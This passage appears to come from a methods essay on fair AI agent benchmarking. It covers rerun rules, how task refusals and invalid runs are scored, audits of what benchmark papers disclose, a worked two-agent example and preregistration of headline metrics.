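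Whether an unavailable package counts against the agent depends on what the evaluator promised. La and colleagues blocked internet access, and their agents tried to reach the network 274 times without success. The time lost counts against the agents because the block was one of the test conditions. If the task description lists a package as available but the installation server is down, the evaluator is at fault. *SkillBuffBench* treats a refused software licence the same way. Lupidi and colleagues kept local copies of pretrained models to reduce interference from download limits at Hugging Face, the site that hosts them. If a package is missing from the supplied environment, the evaluator should fix the environment and repeat the task for every agent, since rerunning only the agents that reported the problem would give them an easier task than the rest.

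Papers disagree most about how to handle blocked model responses. *HEPToolBench* repeated four calls that the provider of Sarvam-105B had rejected without producing any output. Mang and colleagues counted refusals as failures. In *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), agents reproduce experiments from 93 scientific papers. When Anthropic's Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 refuses a task, the system passes it to Opus 5, whose submission determines the score. The refusal still counts in a separate refusal rate, and a refusal without a valid replacement scores zero. *PaperBenchX* also records infrastructure failures separately from an agent's failure to produce a submission that runs.

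This choice affects the ranking. Fable 5 refused 13 of the 93 tasks and Fable 5.1 refused 11. With Opus 5's results in place of the refusals, Fable 5.1 averages 58.2% and ranks second among ten agents, and Fable 5 averages 58.0% and ranks third. If Opus 5 did about as well on the refused tasks as it does on average (52.5%), scoring the refusals as zero would lower Fable 5.1 to about 52.0% and Fable 5 to about 50.6%. They would then rank fourth and fifth, behind Opus 5.

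When a model refuses a task, passing it to another model is justified if customers get the same automatic replacement, but the score then measures the two models together. Someone who has only Fable 5 needs a score that counts refusals as zero. Rerunning the task until the model agrees doesn't give either group the score they need. If a model refuses a task half the time and always solves it otherwise, rerunning would give it a score of 100%, but a user who asks once would succeed only half the time. A rejection because the evaluator's account has reached its usage limit is different, since it has nothing to do with the task.

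The agent can also cause what looks like a set-up failure. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) includes email tasks in which a trap appears only after the agent has written to someone. In a few runs the agent never wrote to anyone, so the trap never appeared. The study counts these runs as the agent's own outcomes and doesn't rerun them.

### Why the rule has to come first

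Because so many cases are arguable, an evaluator who has already seen the scores can nearly always find a reason to repeat a disappointing run. Suppose that an agent succeeds in 40% of runs, and the evaluator finds an excuse to repeat a quarter of the failures once. The expected success rate becomes

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.46

If an agent has a success rate of 0.40 and the evaluator reruns every failure once, its rate rises to 0.64, which is its pass@2 score. A rival with the same underlying success rate would still score 0.40 if its failures were not rerun.

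The bias can arise without bad faith, because evaluators naturally look for technical faults in runs that failed and rarely in runs that passed. Suppose a slow disk affects a fifth of the runs and lowers their success rate from 40% to 20%. Repeating all the affected runs on a working disk gives the correct overall success rate of 40%. If the evaluator repeats only the affected runs that failed and keeps the ones that passed, the overall rate is 42.4%.

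Before the runs start, evaluators should write down which events trigger a rerun, how many attempts are allowed and what happens when those attempts run out. The rule should depend on events in the logs and never on the score. *Accelerate Bench* applies this principle when it chooses the three runs that count, considering only when runs finished and whether they are usable. The 65 usable runs it dropped are therefore not a concern in themselves. They would be if anyone had ordered extra runs after seeing poor scores, but *Accelerate Bench* reports that scheduling depended on missing runs and the provider's availability.

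Records let outsiders check whether a team followed its rule. *SWE-PolyVision* (2026), a benchmark of software repairs that involve images, archives both the lost attempt and its replacement, and lists which one counts. It also does not run paired significance tests on results with many provider faults. The consumer-agent study publishes the number of reruns for each agent, so readers can see whether one agent got many more than another. Such a difference may simply reflect a less reliable provider.

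The same rerun rule can affect agents differently. An agent that makes ten times as many calls loses more runs, and its replacement runs are more likely to survive if they are short. If those runs are short because the agent gave up early, the rule will lower its score. Continuing an interrupted run from where it stopped avoids this bias toward short runs. *Accelerate Bench* did so for Kimi K3 on 16 of the 32 tasks. A continuation is a fair replacement only if the agent gets back its files and history and has no more time than it had left.

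## What a complete report contains, with a worked example

A rerun rule helps readers only if the evaluators publish it, along with the other choices behind their scores. Many benchmark papers leave out these details.

### What papers disclose now

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two reports whose scores differed by about ten points for nominally the same model on the same software benchmark. The scores came from different scaffolds, and after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not tell which one to cite.

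They then audited the papers behind twelve well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four older ones made up of fixed questions or short programming problems. They read each paper together with its public code repository and scored each field 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none. A paper's overall score is the average of the fields that apply to it.

| Field | What full disclosure includes | Agent papers | Older papers |
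|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, number of tasks used, version of the grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | Scaffold version, tools, stopping rule, exact software image | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings | How the model picks its words, and passes per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, dollars or running time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Named categories, with counts by task | 0.31 | 0.62 |
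| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The papers left out cost more often than any other item. No agent paper got full marks for its scaffold and environment, because none gave a digest, a fingerprint calculated from the contents of the software image in which the agents ran. Several gave only a tag, a label that can later point to a different image. Among the agent papers, only the one on AgentBench, a set of eight environments, counted failures by category.

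The zero for cost is wrong for at least one paper, MLE-bench. The web version of that paper failed to load, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored it from its abstract and its repository's front page. The full paper gives the tokens and GPU hours for a pass through the benchmark, and token counts are enough for a 1 under the audit's rules. Correcting the score would raise MLE-bench from 0.30 to 0.50 and the average for agent papers from 0.38 to 0.40. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call the study a pilot, and a single auditor scored each paper once. They found omissions but no false statements.

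A paper could also get full marks in this audit without stating what score an invalid run received. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template for recording an evaluation's details has no entry for this score.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gaps in a database of 101,955 published results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the database lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, most often the limit on output length or the temperature. Every result on an agent benchmark lacked an evaluation plan and evaluation limits. Much of the database comes from automatic converters and leaderboards, so developers may have published some of the missing information elsewhere. The gaps still matter, because in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's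 5% threshold.

Some leaderboards don't reliably identify the model behind each entry. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which ranks agents on real bug reports, and found that only 61 of 134 entries gave a single usable model name.

In MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues ask developers to state the model and scaffold, the hardware and running time, whether the agent had internet access, and whether its prompts contained full or partial solutions to Kaggle contests. OpenAI also asks for separate medal rates at low, medium and high complexity, which are useful because an agent's rank can depend on task complexity. R&D-Agent with GPT-5 won medals in 68.2% of runs on the low-complexity tasks and InternAgent in 62.1%, but over all 75 tasks InternAgent was slightly ahead, at 36.4% to 35.1%. Neither list includes the valid submission rate or the number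 of runs that the team repeated.

### Two invented agents

In this invented example, agents A and B each make five runs on each of four tasks. A score of 0 matches a trivial baseline, and 1 matches the human reference. A run clears the performance floor if it scores above 0.

| Task | Agent | Started | Submitted | Valid | Above floor | Mean of valid runs (count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.60 (5) |
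| 1 | B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.70 (5) |
| 2 | A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 (5) |
| 2 | B | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.65 (3) |
| 3 | A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.40 (5) |
| 3 | B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.60 (2) |
| 4 | A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.30 (4) |
| 4 | B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | ALL FAILED (0) |

A made 19 valid submissions in 20 runs and B made 10. With invalid runs at 0, the penalised means are:

A: (0.60 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 4/5 × 0.30) / 4 = 0.435

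B: (0.70 + 3/5 × 0.65 + 2/5 × 0.60 + 0) / 4 = 0.333

The valid-only mean averages the last column directly. It covers four tasks for A and three for B, because B has no score on task 4.

| Summary | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid submission rate | 95% | 50% |
| Penalised mean | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Valid-only mean | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Valid-only mean on the three shared tasks | 0.50 | 0.65 |

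B's valid runs score higher than A's on all three shared tasks, by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. When failed runs count as zero, B stays ahead only on task 1. It drops to 0.39 against A's 0.50 on task 2, and to 0.24 against A's 0.40 on task 3. B has no valid runs on task 4, where A scores 0.24.

The valid-only means of 0.45 for A and 0.65 for B aren't directly comparable because A's includes task 4, where A does worst, and B's does not. On the tasks they share, A's mean rises to 0.50 and B's stays at 0.65, which reduces B's lead from 0.20 to 0.15. B's 0.60 on task 3 still comes from only two runs, which may have succeeded because they tried something easier.

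Someone who will start an agent once, and use the trivial baseline if it fails, needs the penalised mean and should choose A. With a better fallback, B can be the better choice. If a simple model that scores P on each task replaces every failed run, the averages become 0.435 + 0.05P for A and 0.333 + 0.50P for B, so B scores higher when P exceeds about 0.23. At P = 0.30, B averages 0.48 and A averages 0.45.

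A user who can recognise an invalid file and start again should compare the agents by their shared-task means, where B scores higher. At the observed rates, B would need an average of 1.7 attempts per task to produce a valid file on tasks 1 to 3. For task 4, A is the better choice. Using B for the first three tasks and A for the last gives an average of 0.56, higher than either agent's own average across all four. Readers can see that this combination is worth trying only from the separate rows for each task.

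B's developers would learn most from the counts. Five of B's runs left no file, and five more left a file the grader could not score. Saving a simple solution early might rescue some of the first group, and running the format checker some of the second. The shared-task means suggest that B's reliability needs more attention than its modelling.

### Why the table has these columns

Readers can recalculate all four summaries from the table, using a value other than zero for failures if they prefer. They can also work out how much a second attempt would help by applying the pass@k formula to the "Above floor" column. At least one of two runs scores above the floor on 97.5% of tasks for A and 65% for B.

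The count beside each mean shows how much evidence supports it. Zhou and colleagues similarly use symbols in their task-by-task results for Auto-MD-bench to mark scores from two valid runs and scores from a single run. On the task of predicting sepsis at a new hospital, AI Scientist v2 scored 0.228 and AIDE scored 0.168, but AI Scientist v2's score is marked as coming from one run, while AIDE's is an average of three.

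The words "ALL FAILED" keep the empty cell from being mistaken for a missing result or a measured zero.

The table doesn't show how much the scores of valid runs on a task varied. Readers who want a standard error or the best of five runs need the individual scores. In this example, that means a file with 40 rows, one per run, giving the task, the agent, how the run ended and its score.

### What to state with the table

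The same counts can result from different rules, so the evaluator has to state the rules as well. For the invented example, the statement could be as short as this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Validity rule | The grader can score the file that the agent leaves at the end |
| Performance floor | A score above 0; valid runs below the floor stay in the averages |
| Penalty | An invalid run scores 0 |
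| Weighting | Average the runs within each task, then give the tasks equal weight |
| Rerun rule | Repeat a run once if the logs show a machine or provider fault; after a second fault, count it as invalid |
| Number of runs | Five per task for each agent |
| Error bar | 95% interval from resampling runs within tasks; covers these four tasks only |
| Choice of submission | The agent picks the file with its best validation score |
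| Budget | 24 hours and one A10 graphics card per run, with average tokens per run for each agent |
| Versions | Model, scaffold, benchmark and grader, with the dates of the runs |
| Records | Score, outcome, cause of failure and full log for all 40 runs and any that they replaced |

Several of these items can be reported in a sentence or less. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* states that its 95% intervals hold the tasks fixed and resample the seeds, so readers know the intervals don't cover other tasks. It also separates results that the agent selected by validation score from results selected by hidden test score, and gives the processor, memory and graphics card. In the request to list Orze, warlockee states that internal validation scores alone determined which files to submit, and that the agent ran on an H100, a faster card than the benchmark's default.

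An undisclosed change of budget can make a score unusable. In September 2025, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench found that a company, OpenBlock Labs, had changed the time limits on tasks. They replaced its leaderboard score with a footnote until the company resubmitted (Terminal-Bench, 2025). The maintainers believed the company had acted in good faith, and they clarified their documentation on time limits, so a stated rule might have prevented the problem.

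Agents with the same time limit can cost different amounts to run. In Auto-MD-bench, Codex and Autoresearch had the same time limit and almost the same average score, but Autoresearch used 51.4 million input tokens per run, compared with 26.9 million for Codex. Someone who pays by the token would have good reason to prefer Codex.

Other proposed lists overlap with this one. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends publishing exact versions, full logs, failure categories, bootstrap intervals and the conditions tested. Its list has no rule for scoring failed runs, and in the invented example the choice of that rule alone determines which agent wins.

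Recording most of this doesn't have to take much work. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote about 30 lines of code for each of two open-source agent programs to save the details of a run to a file when it ends. A person still has to supply the validity and rerun rules.

Full disclosure may also show that two results should not be compared. In *Praxist* (2026), every agent in the main MLE-bench results ran on the same pool of hardware and had the same grader. The paper does not compare these results with the public leaderboard, because leaderboard entries follow different run conventions and average several seeds.

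### Naming the headline metric in advance

One objection to reporting so many figures is that developers get more chances to pick a flattering one. A's developers could accurately advertise a penalised mean of 0.435 against B's 0.333, and B's could accurately advertise a valid-only mean of 0.65 against A's 0.45.

Choosing among metrics also produces more false findings. If two agents are equally good and an evaluator makes four independent comparisons at the 5% significance level, there is an 18.5% chance that at least one shows a significant difference. Metrics computed from the same runs are correlated, so the actual chance is lower, but still above 5%.

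Developers can address this by naming one headline metric before the runs start and publishing the other figures as supporting detail. Publishing fewer figures would not solve the problem, because developers could still calculate all of them privately and release the best.

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues for such commitments in experiments on how AI agents behave. One simulation tested anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards an irrelevant number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a researcher could have reported either one.

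Vaccaro's template for a public plan requires researchers to name the main outcome and the statistical test, and to decide in advance how to handle malformed or refused responses, for example by excluding them or trying again. Evaluators of machine-learning agents face almost the same decision with invalid runs.

Vaccaro considers traditional benchmarks less exposed to this problem because their test sets and metrics are fixed. That is largely true of MLE-bench, whose headline metric has been the medal rate since 2024. After seeing some results, though, a team can still choose between the full benchmark and Lite, or between one pass and three. Researchers who introduce their own average have even more freedom.

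Advance plans are useful in machine-learning engineering because, although runs are expensive, the summary is easy to change afterwards. For example, one line of code turns B's 0.333 into 0.65. Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in advance plans when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap repetition makes it easier to keep searching until something works.

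It is harder to stop evaluators from trying many set-ups privately and then registering the one that worked. Vaccaro's template calls for them to disclose their pilot tests, which deters dishonesty but doesn't prevent it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a stronger protection, which is to register a plan before the models to be tested exist. The researchers first tried their method on 14 available models. On 25 March 2026 they registered the full protocol, including rules for which future models would qualify, and then tested the six eligible models released afterwards. They treated only the test of the first of these six models as confirmatory.

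A benchmark's maintainers could do the same with each new model. This would work less well for a company testing its own agent, because the company can keep adjusting the agent until it scores well on the registered metric.

Preregistered plans seem to be rare for benchmarks. The database by Reuel and colleagues has a field for a link to such a plan, and it is empty for all 635 benchmarks. But the field is part of a new format they created, so it may be empty partly because nobody had asked for a link before.

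A plan can allow for what evaluators don't yet know. Vaccaro accepts staged designs if evaluators set the rules for each stage beforehand. An evaluator could make three pilot runs per task to measure how much the results vary, then use a formula chosen in advance to set the number of runs for the main comparison.

For the invented example, the commitment could be one sentence: "The headline result is the penalised mean over four tasks, with five runs per task and a score of 0 for each invalid run." A's lead of 0.10 would then be the main result, and B's better scores on valid runs would be a secondary finding to test again. If the evaluators later decided that the shared-task mean suited their users better, they could explain why, but they would still have to report the penalised mean first.
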